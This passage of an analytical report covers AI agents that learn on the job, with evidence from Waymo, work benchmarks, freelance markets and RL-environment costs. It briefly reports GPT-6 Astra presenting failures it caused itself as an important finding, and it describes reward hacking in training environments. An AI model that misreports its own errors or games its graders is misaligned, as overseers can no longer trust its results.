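Slow feedback mainly delays the early gains. Suppose the agent learns only after six months whether a task succeeded, as with the hotel contracts. In the illustrative model with *a* = 2 and no limit on work, the first halving of errors then takes 14 months instead of four, and the second comes after about 30 months instead of 13. In the long run, errors still fall as time to the power −0.75, because six months becomes a small part of the time between halvings.

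Even a fixed delay between finishing a task and learning from it prevents an explosive loop from reaching infinity in finite time. With a six-month delay, the agent works only with lessons from tasks it finished at least six months earlier, so it can complete only a finite number of new tasks in any six-month period. Growth can still keep accelerating.

### Do later copies learn less?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that learning from use will probably have diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, and the next thousand would learn less. Patel doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed, and suggests that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies.

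One reply is that many jobs have a long tail of rare cases. Suppose a tenth of consulting work consists of 100,000 unusual kinds of problem, each coming up once in a million cases, and each AI consultant handles 100 cases. The first thousand consultants would together see about 9.5% of the unusual kinds. The next thousand would see another 8.6%, so they would learn nearly as much about rare problems as the first thousand did. But 50,000 consultants would together see more than 99% of the unusual kinds, and the millionth consultant would almost certainly see nothing new.

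In this example, Patel is right about the millionth copy but too pessimistic about the second thousand copies. Real problems also differ in how rare they are. If some occur once in a thousand cases and others once in a billion, copies will keep encountering new problems at a slowly falling rate, which can produce roughly the power law that Patel suggests. The simple model already assumes a power law, so diminishing returns to copies do not rule out acceleration. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much additional work each improvement brings in.

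Customers can also respond more strongly to improvements in handling rare cases. The economists Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?* that a self-driving system might reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of use and need far more to reach 99%, let alone 99.99%. Yet the last improvements may be worth the most, because they make the system safe enough to use widely. But a service that recommends films gains little from handling unusual viewers perfectly.

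The number *a* is therefore unlikely to be constant. If the wholesaler must have a clerk check every reply, reducing the agent's errors from 8% to 4% may not change how much work the wholesaler gives it. But if 1% is low enough to stop checking, going from 2% to 1% could greatly increase the agent's work at once. A real loop might speed up at such thresholds and slow down between them.

For some products, the gains from wider use level off almost immediately. Hagiu and Wright give the example of Nest's smart thermostat, which quickly learns what temperatures its owner likes. Nest was first on the market, but it now faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell.

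### Evidence from driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has one of the longest public records of an AI system in use. Waymo's safety data show that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas it analyses. That is 38 times the mileage at the time of an early comparison with human drivers (Kusano and colleagues, 2023). If the crash rate fell with experience as errors do in the illustrative model, it should have dropped by about two thirds since then.

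The table shows how many fewer crashes the cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The second row comes from Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* and covers only Phoenix and San Francisco. The later rows come from Waymo's own updates.

| Driverless miles so far | Injury crashes | Airbag crashes | Serious-injury crashes |
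|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% fewer | – | – |
| 44 million | – | 83% fewer | – |
| 170 million | 82% fewer | 83% fewer | 92% fewer |
| 221 million | 82% fewer | 82% fewer | 94% fewer |
| 271 million | 82% fewer | 82% fewer | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers by this measure, but their advantage has hardly changed. The apparent progress on serious crashes is based on very few crashes. Judging from the percentages, there had been about three by March 2026 and still about three by June.

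These are running totals, which can hide recent improvement. Subtracting Waymo's March figures from its June figures leaves about 25 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.5 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to March. However, the expected human rate, calculated the same way, also fell from 3.9 to about 3.2, either because the newer miles were on easier streets or because Waymo revised its human data. Waymo's crash rate in the latest quarter was therefore about 84% below the expected human rate, which is close to the earlier figures.

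Part of the explanation is that Waymo can't prevent many of the remaining crashes by improving its own driving. Of the 167 injury crashes that Waymo lists by type, 88 were rear-end collisions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better driving, such as gentler braking, can prevent some of the crashes in which Waymo's cars are hit from behind, but probably not most.

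Waymo may also be using its improvements to expand to more places instead of lowering its crash rate. According to Waymo, in 2026 it opened its service to the public in Dallas and Houston, prepared to drive without a human in four more cities and planned freeway tests in Dallas. A company that requires each new area to meet a fixed safety standard would have a flat crash rate even if its system were learning quickly. The kinds of driving the system can handle would be a better measure of progress, but they are much harder to chart.

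Waymo's results in new cities suggest that pooled experience carries over from one city to another. In Atlanta, its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles but had 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, compared with 71% fewer in Phoenix after 92 million miles. Atlanta's figure rests on about seven crashes, and human drivers crash much more often there than in Phoenix, so the difference does not show that the newer service is better.

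Lessons from driving should be easier to pool than those from office jobs as different as accounting and video editing, because driving is one job with fairly uniform rules and a crash is usually obvious at once. Waymo also had to be very safe before it could carry passengers without a driver, so much of its learning came earlier and does not appear in these figures. An office agent can start on easy work with a person checking it, so its customers may see more of the rapid early gains. Even for driving, Waymo's record covers limited conditions, since the cars in the data drove only on city roads that the company had already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

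Waymo's record is therefore weak evidence about how fast office agents will learn, but it is better evidence that use can grow rapidly without the error rate falling.

### Will the leading company pull ahead?

In the August 2026 essay on Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicts that continual learning will increase the advantage of being ahead, because the best model will have more work, and more complicated work, to learn from.

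In the simple model, the answer depends on whether *ab* is above 1. Suppose two companies follow the growing-workload column of the earlier table, but one starts four months after the other. Thirteen months after the leader starts, its AI makes errors on 4% of tasks and the rival's on 5%. After 37 months, the figures are 2.0% and 2.2%. The rival closes most of the gap because each further improvement takes the leader longer. If *ab* were above 1, the gap would widen instead.

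Patel predicts that companies will release models sooner to avoid losing months of experience. Four months of experience help a company a lot when it is entering a new kind of work, but much less once it has years of records. A company also loses experience if it releases a bad version. If customers respond to errors as in the example, a company whose update doubles the error rate eventually loses three quarters of its work.

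The example assumes that each company's workload depends only on its own error rate. But if every customer picks the better product, the rival gets no work and learns nothing. Hagiu and Wright (2020) analyse this harsher competition in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. In their main model, two companies set prices in each period and all the customers choose the better offer. The winner learns from serving them, which makes it easier to win again.

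Even so, the company with less data can win if it has more left to learn. Suppose learning has added £10 a year to the value of an established company's product and can add no more. A newcomer's learning has added £6 and would add another £2 for each year it won, up to £14. If both companies value each year's profits at 90% of the previous year's, the newcomer's learning is worth the equivalent of £12.20 a year. That is more than the established company's £10, so the newcomer can afford to sell at a loss until it catches up. If they value each year's profits at only half the previous year's, the newcomer's learning is worth £7.90 a year and the established company wins. AI companies with patient investors are closer to the first case.

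Rivals can also copy what a leader has learned. Irwin found that memory-chip makers learned three times as much from their own output as from the same amount of a competitor's. At that rate, a company with a third of the leader's output would have 60% as much useful experience as the leader, because it also learns from the leader's output. Hagiu and Wright argue in *Is knowledge power?* that improvements customers can see, such as a better screen layout, are easy to copy, while those hidden in a company's internal procedures are hard to copy.

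In the December 2025 essay, Patel similarly argued that user data and other supposed sources of a lasting advantage had done little to reduce competition, and that the three leading AI companies kept overtaking one another every month or so. Patel suggested that rumours, reverse engineering and hiring from rivals might explain this. Patel also expected continual learning to arrive gradually and other companies to copy the first partial success soon after. This is hard to reconcile with the later prediction that the leaders will gain a clear and lasting advantage, unless the data from use proves much harder to copy than the method.

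Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data is created and who can use it, more than from owning a large collection. Her case study is Google's illegal search monopoly. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Mercatus Center, 2025) takes the opposite view of generative AI, because developers can buy training data or get it from open sources. Each may be right about a different kind of data. A new company can buy books and hire experts to write problems, but it can't easily buy a record of the corrections a rival's customers made yesterday.

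### Could customers become locked in?

Patel says that users can currently switch AI models without difficulty, for example by starting a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finishing it with Anthropic's Claude Code. This is only one user's experience, and a bank that has built approvals and security checks around one supplier would probably find switching harder. But if a programmer can switch this easily even halfway through a project, the leading companies do not yet have the lock-in that Patel predicts.

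Patel expects that to change when a model learns about each customer. Switching suppliers would then be like firing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement from scratch, so suppliers could charge much more.

Hagiu and Wright's model suggests that this advantage has limits. They distinguish learning that helps only the customer it came from, as with a thermostat, from learning that helps every customer. The first kind makes existing customers reluctant to leave but does not help attract new ones. They find that the winning company earns less from the first kind than from the second, because customers who think ahead will demand a lower price before they become dependent. A company is best protected when it has both kinds, because each customer then has a personal reason to stay and also wants the product everyone else uses, since it will improve fastest.

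The loss from switching also depends on where the agent keeps its lessons. The wholesaler could give its notes about second vans to another supplier's agent the same day. It could not transfer lessons held in the model's weights, but the new supplier could train on records of old disputes and their outcomes if the wholesaler had kept them. Suppose the experienced agent at first saves the wholesaler £500 a month more than a new one would, and the new one catches up steadily over six months. Switching would cost about £1,500 in lost savings. If agents learned faster and caught up in two months, it would cost about £500. Better continual learning could therefore weaken lock-in if customers keep their own records.

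Patel also expects AI companies to give discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, or to refuse their best models to those who don't. This fits Hagiu and Wright's model, in which companies accept losses now to learn from customers. The model also suggests a role for governments, such as making the leading company share its data, but Hagiu and Wright warn that this can backfire, because a rival that expects to receive the data later has less reason to offer customers low prices now. In *Data-enabled learning*, a companion article on policy, they conclude that advantages from data usually lock customers in less than ordinary network effects do, such as a telephone network becoming more useful as more people join.

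If later copies do learn less, discounts for data should be largest for unusual work. An AI company that has already handled a million invoice disputes would gain little from the wholesaler's records. It might pay much more to learn from a shipping insurer whose claims each involve a different country's law.

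## Could AI that learns on the job replace whole workers?

When an employer uses an AI agent to automate a task, the person who used to do it has time for other work. If the agent takes over enough tasks, the employer can cut a job and divide its remaining tasks among other staff. Replacing a worker is harder because the agent would have to take over the whole job, with the same duties, colleagues and software, while the company changed nothing else. People in the AI industry call a system that could do this a drop-in worker.

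The packaging wholesaler's invoice agent automates a task. Suppose five clerks each spend 40% of their time on disputes, and the rest on chasing hauliers, training new staff and covering for the credit controller. The agent frees two clerks' worth of hours. The wholesaler may then keep all five clerks and deal with its backlog, or keep only three, eliminating two jobs even though the agent could not do either of them.

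AI could cause job losses without being able to replace whole workers. Drop-in AI workers would speed up those losses, because a company could hire them in weeks instead of taking years to redesign jobs around AI.

### What a job holds besides tasks

After six months, a clerk knows which haulier loses its paperwork and which customer doubles its order before Easter. This kind of context is probably the easiest part of a job for a learning system to acquire. Patel complained in his 2025 essay on Dwarkesh Podcast that the coding agent Claude Code often undid an earlier improvement because the summary it kept left out the reason for the change. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a remedy. The model can keep notes during a long session and search earlier parts of it for anything the notes missed.

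Unwritten rules are harder for the agent to learn. The clerks may all know to phone the largest customer about a small debt and never to email. The agent finds out only if it breaks the rule and someone tells it, and a busy manager may just apologise to the customer without correcting the agent.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) gives some idea of how much such rules matter in programming. The company licensed private code from real businesses, each with its own conventions, and tested agents on ten tasks in it. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%. OpenAI lists the same model at 67.4% on DeepSWE, another software engineering test. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar conventions, because the private tasks may also be harder and there were only ten of them.

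Jobs also include rare cases, such as a flooded warehouse or a customer that goes bankrupt owing money. A learning system could eventually handle these better than a person, since one clerk might see two bankruptcies in a career, while a supplier's system that pools experience from many firms could learn from thousands. It would still need information on how this wholesaler treats a customer of twenty years.

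Learning on the job doesn't make an AI agent accountable for its mistakes in the way a worker is. If a clerk gives away £5,000, the manager can demand an explanation or dismiss the clerk, and a negligent doctor can lose the right to practise. An agent has no wages or licence to lose, so someone else has to answer for its mistakes. The supplier could agree to pay for them, and a long record of live work would help an insurer set the price. However, continual learning makes that record less useful, because the system will have changed somewhat since the record was made.

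Missing context may not be the main obstacle. In a comment on Patel's essay, Greenblatt argued that something else limited AI systems on most useful tasks. He wrote that in software engineering they could not match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused or managed the work badly. Models have become much better at programming since then, but the distinction still matters because a company can fix missing context by letting the system learn on the job, whereas confusion may need a better model.

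### Reliability over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result, it completes a 20-step task about 67% of the time (0.98^20). Checking raises this rate greatly. The table assumes that the agent corrects every mistake a check catches.

| Each step right | No checks | Checks catch half of mistakes | Checks catch 90% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
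| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 98% | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

To complete 99% of these tasks without checks, the agent would have to cut its error rate per step fortyfold, from 2% to 0.05%. If halving its errors takes ten times the experience, as in the earlier learning-curve example, it would need about 200,000 times as much experience. A check that catches 97.5% of mistakes achieves the same result immediately. A company that wants a reliable agent soon will usually gain more from better checks than from more practice.

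The difficulty is finding something that can check the work. Automatic tests do much of this for code, and developers increasingly use a second AI agent for other work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes using this method on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test built from real freelance projects. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so a critic agent opens the files, compares them with the client's brief and sends them back until it approves them or the money runs out. The researchers say this improves results, but they don't say by how much.

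The same researchers also built an automated judge to decide whether a client would accept a project. They adjusted it until its approval rate for older models matched that of human reviewers, then tried it on newer ones. It approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human reviewers approved 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it approved was unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a checker has to open the model in the right software. Current agents are often bad at using such software, so an AI checker tends to miss the mistakes that an AI worker makes.

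A person can check the agent's answers instead, but that takes time. Say a clerk needs 15 minutes to handle a dispute and 5 minutes to check the agent's answer. A hundred disputes take 25 hours by hand. If the agent is right 67% of the time, checking every answer and redoing the wrong ones takes about 17 hours. If the agent learns until it is right 90% of the time, the total falls to about 11 hours. More than three quarters of that is checking, which the wholesaler can eliminate only when it trusts the agent enough to stop.

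On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly with the number of hours a professional had needed. Real projects therefore don't behave exactly like a chain of equally risky steps, which would fail more often as it got longer. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The arithmetic describes routine office procedures better than creative work, where an agent either has the skill or lacks it.

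### Why the remaining human work can gain value

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a theory of production in which one badly done task can ruin everything else. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form:

expected value = *V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *V* is the value of a perfect product and each *q* is the chance that one task goes well. Because the terms multiply, doing one task better makes every other task more important.

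An AI system that improves one part of a job can make a person who is skilled at another part more valuable, even if it doesn't help them with that part. Suppose the wholesaler bids for a contract worth £10,000 in profit. It has to get its costs right, which it manages 70% of the time, and then negotiate. Replacing a negotiator who succeeds 60% of the time with one who succeeds 80% of the time raises the average profit per bid by £1,400. If an AI system raises the accuracy of the costs to 95%, the same change of negotiator raises it by £1,900.

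*扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article about the freelance platform Upwork on the Chinese business site Huxiu, mentions an experienced freelance marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients and raised her hourly rate by 20%.

Skills that AI can copy lose value instead. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly asking rate became more useful. Clients had apparently started to treat the freelancers as interchangeable and choose the cheaper ones. This is consistent with Kremer's theory, in which only the tasks that machines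 can't do become more valuable.

Whether people keep their jobs also depends on how much demand for their work grows. If AI takes over 80% of the hours in a job, one person can do the work of five, so employment holds up only if demand grows fivefold. That could happen with software, because many companies want programs they can't currently afford, but a wholesaler whose staff handle invoice disputes has no reason to want more disputes.

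The protection also ends abruptly. As the machine's share of the hours rises from 80% to 95%, the remaining human work becomes scarcer and more important. At 100%, human work loses its value to the employer. Good wages for the people who do the last few tasks are therefore weak evidence that their jobs are safe.

A company built around AI from the start may not need to automate those last tasks, because it can avoid them. A new wholesaler could have drivers scan every box at the customer's door and let customers see the record. This would prevent most disputes about missing boxes, so the company would never hire clerks to settle them or need a drop-in AI worker to replace those clerks. An established competitor would have to change its vans, contracts and staff to do the same.

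OpenAI's *How AI-native companies turn workflows into operating capability* (2026) describes three young companies that work somewhat like this. At Basis, which makes agents for accountants, an agent takes new employees through their first-day setup, which now takes 30 minutes instead of two hours. When new employees keep asking the same question, the personnel team adds the answer to the agent's instructions. At Clay, which makes sales software, one employee gave every customer account its own agent. These agents update their files overnight, and another agent turns the updates into a short list of priorities each morning. At Exa Labs, an agent looks for software that could use the company's search service, writes the necessary code and tests it.

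These agents improve through use, mainly because people revise the agents' instructions. But people at Exa still decide which opportunities matter and review the code before release, and Clay's employee saves about an hour a night. OpenAI sells the software and picked the examples, and it gives no figures on how many people the companies would otherwise have hired. The examples show how companies can redesign work around agents, but they provide very little evidence about whether agents could replace whole workers.

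### Tests on whole pieces of work

Several organisations now test AI systems on complete pieces of paid work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, such as floor plans, animations and product designs. For each project, three reviewers compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

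OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals wrote the tasks, which mostly involve research and writing. According to Epoch AI, an expert then compares a person's work with a model's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares both tests with APEX-Agents, which the expert-work platform Mercor built from tasks in banking, consulting and law. Mercor hides the relevant files among irrelevant ones, as they would be in a real office.

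Two newer tests come closer to a real job. In the first, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models each got 11 tasks, a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would have. The models had one attempt and no help. The second test, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which duties change and the agent must follow the organisation's rules, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

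| Test | Average human time | Measure | Top score at the date shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Projects a client would accept | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | 7 hours | Wins and ties against professionals | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Tasks completed correctly | 30% (February 2026) |
| Epoch's own tasks | – | Share of the staff standard met | 65% (October 2026) |
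| ORGWorld | 9 hours | Workdays completed | 69.6% (December 2026) |

The scores have risen quickly. In September 2025, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported a top GDPval score of 47.6%. The best RLI score was 2.5% in October 2025. The following July, Import AI (2026) reported a best score of 16.1%, which the Center for AI Safety now gives as 15.8%. Claude Fable 5 achieved that score, and Anthropic has since released two newer versions, so the best current system would probably do better.

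Better models account for only part of the rise in RLI scores. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had up to 24 hours, professional software and a critic to check its work. Brand and Burnham point out that the earliest agents had only an hour and little of the right software, so the first scores probably understated what the models could do.

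Cost is also an obstacle at this success rate. If every attempt used the full $150 budget, each acceptable project from Fable 5 would cost about $950, while the freelancers charged an average of $633. The client would also have to pick out the acceptable attempt. At a 50% success rate, the cost would fall to $300 per acceptable project. Adoption could therefore jump once a model becomes cheaper than a person.

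In November 2026, Patel said that AI systems were still worse than people at almost everything. But in GDPval, experts judged the model's work to be at least as good as a person's in about three quarters of cases. Part of the explanation is that the model gets everything it needs in one clear request, and writing such a request can be half the work.

At Epoch, the models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of its runs could not produce an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included far too much information, although it had plenty of examples to copy.

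Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% on this test doesn't mean that 65% of the job is automated. They had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, Hong repeated the test with the newest models, and none met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

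Some practitioners disagree. The newsletter Latent Space tried GPT-6 Astra on every practical task its writers could think of, using more than 20 billion tokens, and called the model one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers. Software engineering has the best automatic checks of any field, so both judgements could be right about different kinds of work.

### Why a real post is different

These tests leave out much of what makes a job difficult. The RLI excludes physical work, projects that involve talking to the client and projects whose results take a long time to appear. GDPval and APEX-Agents don't allow conversation either. Patel's example in the 2025 essay was preparing a small business's taxes. This means finding receipts on various websites, deciding which expenses count and emailing people until they send their invoices. Almost all of the difficulty would disappear if someone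 collected the documents first. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do the whole job as well as a competent manager could in a week.

A job also lasts longer than a day. If Fable 5.2 completes 69.6% of ORGWorld's simulated days, and one day's result doesn't affect the next, it would get through only about 16% of five-day weeks without failing a day. Employees have bad days too, but they often notice the next day what they got wrong. ORGWorld can't show whether the agent would do the same, because each simulation ends after one day.

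In other ways, the tests are too strict. An agent at work can ask a colleague for help, and its employer can give it only the tasks it does well. It also works much faster than a person. In the first GDPval study, models finished tasks roughly a hundred times faster than the experts. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. They would rather test fields such as chip design and finance, where employers will use strong models first because the models are worth their high price there. An average across occupations can hide complete automation in a few of them.

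These tests all measure how an agent performs on its first day in the job, not after two months. Employees are usually at their worst on the first day, and an AI that learned at work would be too, so the tests could underestimate it considerably.

Learning on the job would help much more in some of these cases than in others. The RLI's freelance projects need little knowledge of the client's company, yet the RLI has the lowest scores in the table. Scale Labs found that the most common problems in the early failures were amateurish quality (45.6% of failed projects) and incomplete work (35.7%). Those agents lacked skill more than context, which supports Greenblatt's view. Learning on the job would help more with Epoch's charts, because an agent that had received a year of a designer's corrections would probably stop overcrowding the charts.

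### Who uses AI at work in late 2026

Generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The personal computer and the internet both spread more slowly. Companies differ widely in how much they use AI. OpenAI reports that the 10% of firms that use it most now generate 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January 2026. If agents are taking over whole jobs anywhere, it is most likely in these firms. But heavy use can also mean that employees are delegating more of their own work, as at Clay.

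AI's financial effects are hard to find in company accounts. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports an analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. It found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker have stayed flat outside the seven largest technology companies. If the other companies had replaced many employees while producing as much as before, their revenue per worker should have risen. Customers may be getting much of the benefit instead. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026, generative AI was worth $172 billion a year more to US consumers than they paid for it.

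### Replacement, weak hiring and blame

People often count three different things as jobs lost to AI. A company may give an employee's work to an AI system and dismiss the employee. It may keep its staff but hire fewer new people. Or it may lay people off for some other reason and mention AI in the announcement.

Announcements of job cuts are the easiest to count, but they don't separate the three. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites a report by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted 300,749 job cuts, made for any reason, that US employers announced in the first four months of 2026. Companies that blame AI may be exaggerating its role, because investors would rather hear about AI than about falling sales. Announcements also miss the jobs that disappear when companies stop replacing people who leave.

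Some of these people lost their jobs because of the cost of AI. The Challenger report suggests that even where AI isn't replacing technology workers, companies are spending the money that paid for their jobs on AI. Oracle, for example, began layoffs in March 2026 that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 people while it spent more on data centres.

Weak hiring shows up most clearly among young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from millions of US workers. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The economists suggest that AI can replace knowledge from books and courses more easily than knowledge from experience. Some of the fall could also reflect technology companies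 cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The study compares workers within the same firms to allow for this, but it can't rule out every other cause.

Freelance work shows a similar pattern. According to Huxiu, entry-level projects fell from nearly 15% of projects on Upwork in 2024 to under 9% in 2025. The number of entry-level projects then fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork's management says AI has mainly hurt contracts of $500 or less. A client who can now write product descriptions with a chatbot doesn't post the job. Freelancers sell individual tasks, so they can lose income to AI even if it can't do anyone's whole job.

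There is new work too, though not always for the same people. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork rose by 90% in a year, but the average payment fell by 13%, and almost half of the AI-related technical projects required expert experience. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours than other projects. The larger budgets and the falling average payment could both be true if AI-related projects are getting smaller as more freelancers learn to do them.

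Call centres are a good place to look for AI replacing whole workers, because they employ many people to do similar tasks and companies already sell chatbots for those tasks. Even there, the cause of a layoff is often unclear. In February 2026 the clothing company H&M announced plans to lay off 181 people at a customer-service call centre in Chicago, but Broady and colleagues note that H&M did not give AI as the reason in its announcement. The company could have been replacing these workers with chatbots, moving the work somewhere cheaper or responding to a fall in calls.

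Older statistics are more reassuring but less relevant, because they predate agents that can finish a day's work. Broady and colleagues find that US occupations well suited to AI, judging by how people used Microsoft's Copilot, gained both jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. They also check Frey and Osborne's estimate that about 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Employment grew more slowly or fell in the occupations Frey and Osborne considered riskier, compared with the safest ones, but wages rose in every group.

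### Is learning from deployment behind the job losses?

So far there is hardly any direct evidence that AI that learns on the job is replacing whole workers. Young people's employment began to fall in late 2022, well before Airbnb's trial with 40 support workers in 2025 and Cursor's description of its live training in 2026. Clients who used chatbots in place of writers and translators mostly used general models with fixed weights, which were available to anyone on the day of their release.

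The test results suggest the same thing. The top RLI score rose about sixfold in nine months because of new models, better harnesses and bigger budgets. No agent carried over what it learned from one project to the next. The systems that did learn from live use mostly improved by a few per cent, and Airbnb's system helped support workers rather than replacing them.

Workplace use has probably contributed more indirectly than directly. Companies choose which tasks to simulate partly by looking at what customers ask for, and customers' payments help to fund the next model. Some of a new model's ability to do office work therefore comes from earlier models' use in offices. Nobody has published an estimate of how much, and employment statistics can't provide one, because they would show the same job losses however the model learned the work.

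If experienced workers have kept their jobs because they know things that aren't written down, an AI system that learned those things at work would threaten their jobs too. Employers could then lose their reason to prefer a clerk with ten years at the company to an AI agent with ten months there.

A fairly simple experiment could show whether this is happening. A supplier could give the same model to a few hundred similar companies, let it learn from its work in half of them and keep it fixed in the others. After a year, the supplier could compare how many tasks people still check, how many jobs the companies have left unfilled and whether the experienced staff are still there.

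## Can AI become broadly capable without working in the real economy?

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Tom Reed, 2026) argues that once AI systems can do AI research, they will not soon build successors that are good at everything else. Many people in the industry expect that they will. If those people are right, an AI company could teach its models almost every job inside a data centre, without workplace records or patient employers.

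The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people try to optimize it. Reed thinks an AI system improving itself in isolation would keep getting better at its developers' tests without getting much better at the work those tests are meant to represent.

### Reed's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Most skills take practice, for AI systems as for people.
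2. Developers don't have the data that would let their models practise most kinds of work.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't supply the missing data.
5. Superintelligence across most fields therefore has to wait until companies put AI to work throughout the economy.

Reed supports the first step by pointing to how uneven AI systems' skills are. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. If AI had a single general ability that rose with each new model, its skills should be more even.

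Reed points out that the internet is full of writing about work but contains few records of people doing it. Code is the main exception, because a program posted online is the work itself. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching models to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. In Reed's view, most other jobs are still in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

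Reed concedes that an AI company could build its own version of parts of the economy, for example by opening factories and having the workers wear cameras. That would also be slow and expensive. Coding and some legal and marketing work are easier, because AI companies do this work themselves and can learn from their own staff.

### How developers build practice

Developers already give models a lot of artificial practice in RL environments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI about how companies build these environments. A copy of one program, such as Excel, can support hundreds of tasks, each with its own instruction and automatic grader.

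Tasks have to be the right difficulty, since the model learns nothing from one it always passes or always fails. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time at first, and one suggested dropping a task once its success rate reached about 70%. Their biggest worry was reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the program in which someone has already fixed it.

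| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | $2,400 |

The last figure comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. It assumes that the developer uses the task five times, and that each time the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, which costs $480. Mechanize sells environments and was arguing that buyers should pay for good ones, so it had a reason to choose a high figure.

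These prices are low enough for a large AI company to cover a lot of ordinary work. If there are 1,000 occupations, and each needs ten software copies at $100,000 each and 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each, the total is $2 billion. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, and SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies. Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Google was in talks with Mechanize, which had about 35 people, over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Google has since completed the deal to bring in Mechanize's staff, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

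The harder problem is that the same job differs from one workplace to the next. In the December 2025 essay, Patel described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn to do this. Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so someone would have to build a new training process for every laboratory and every small task, while a human assistant just needs to be shown what to do.

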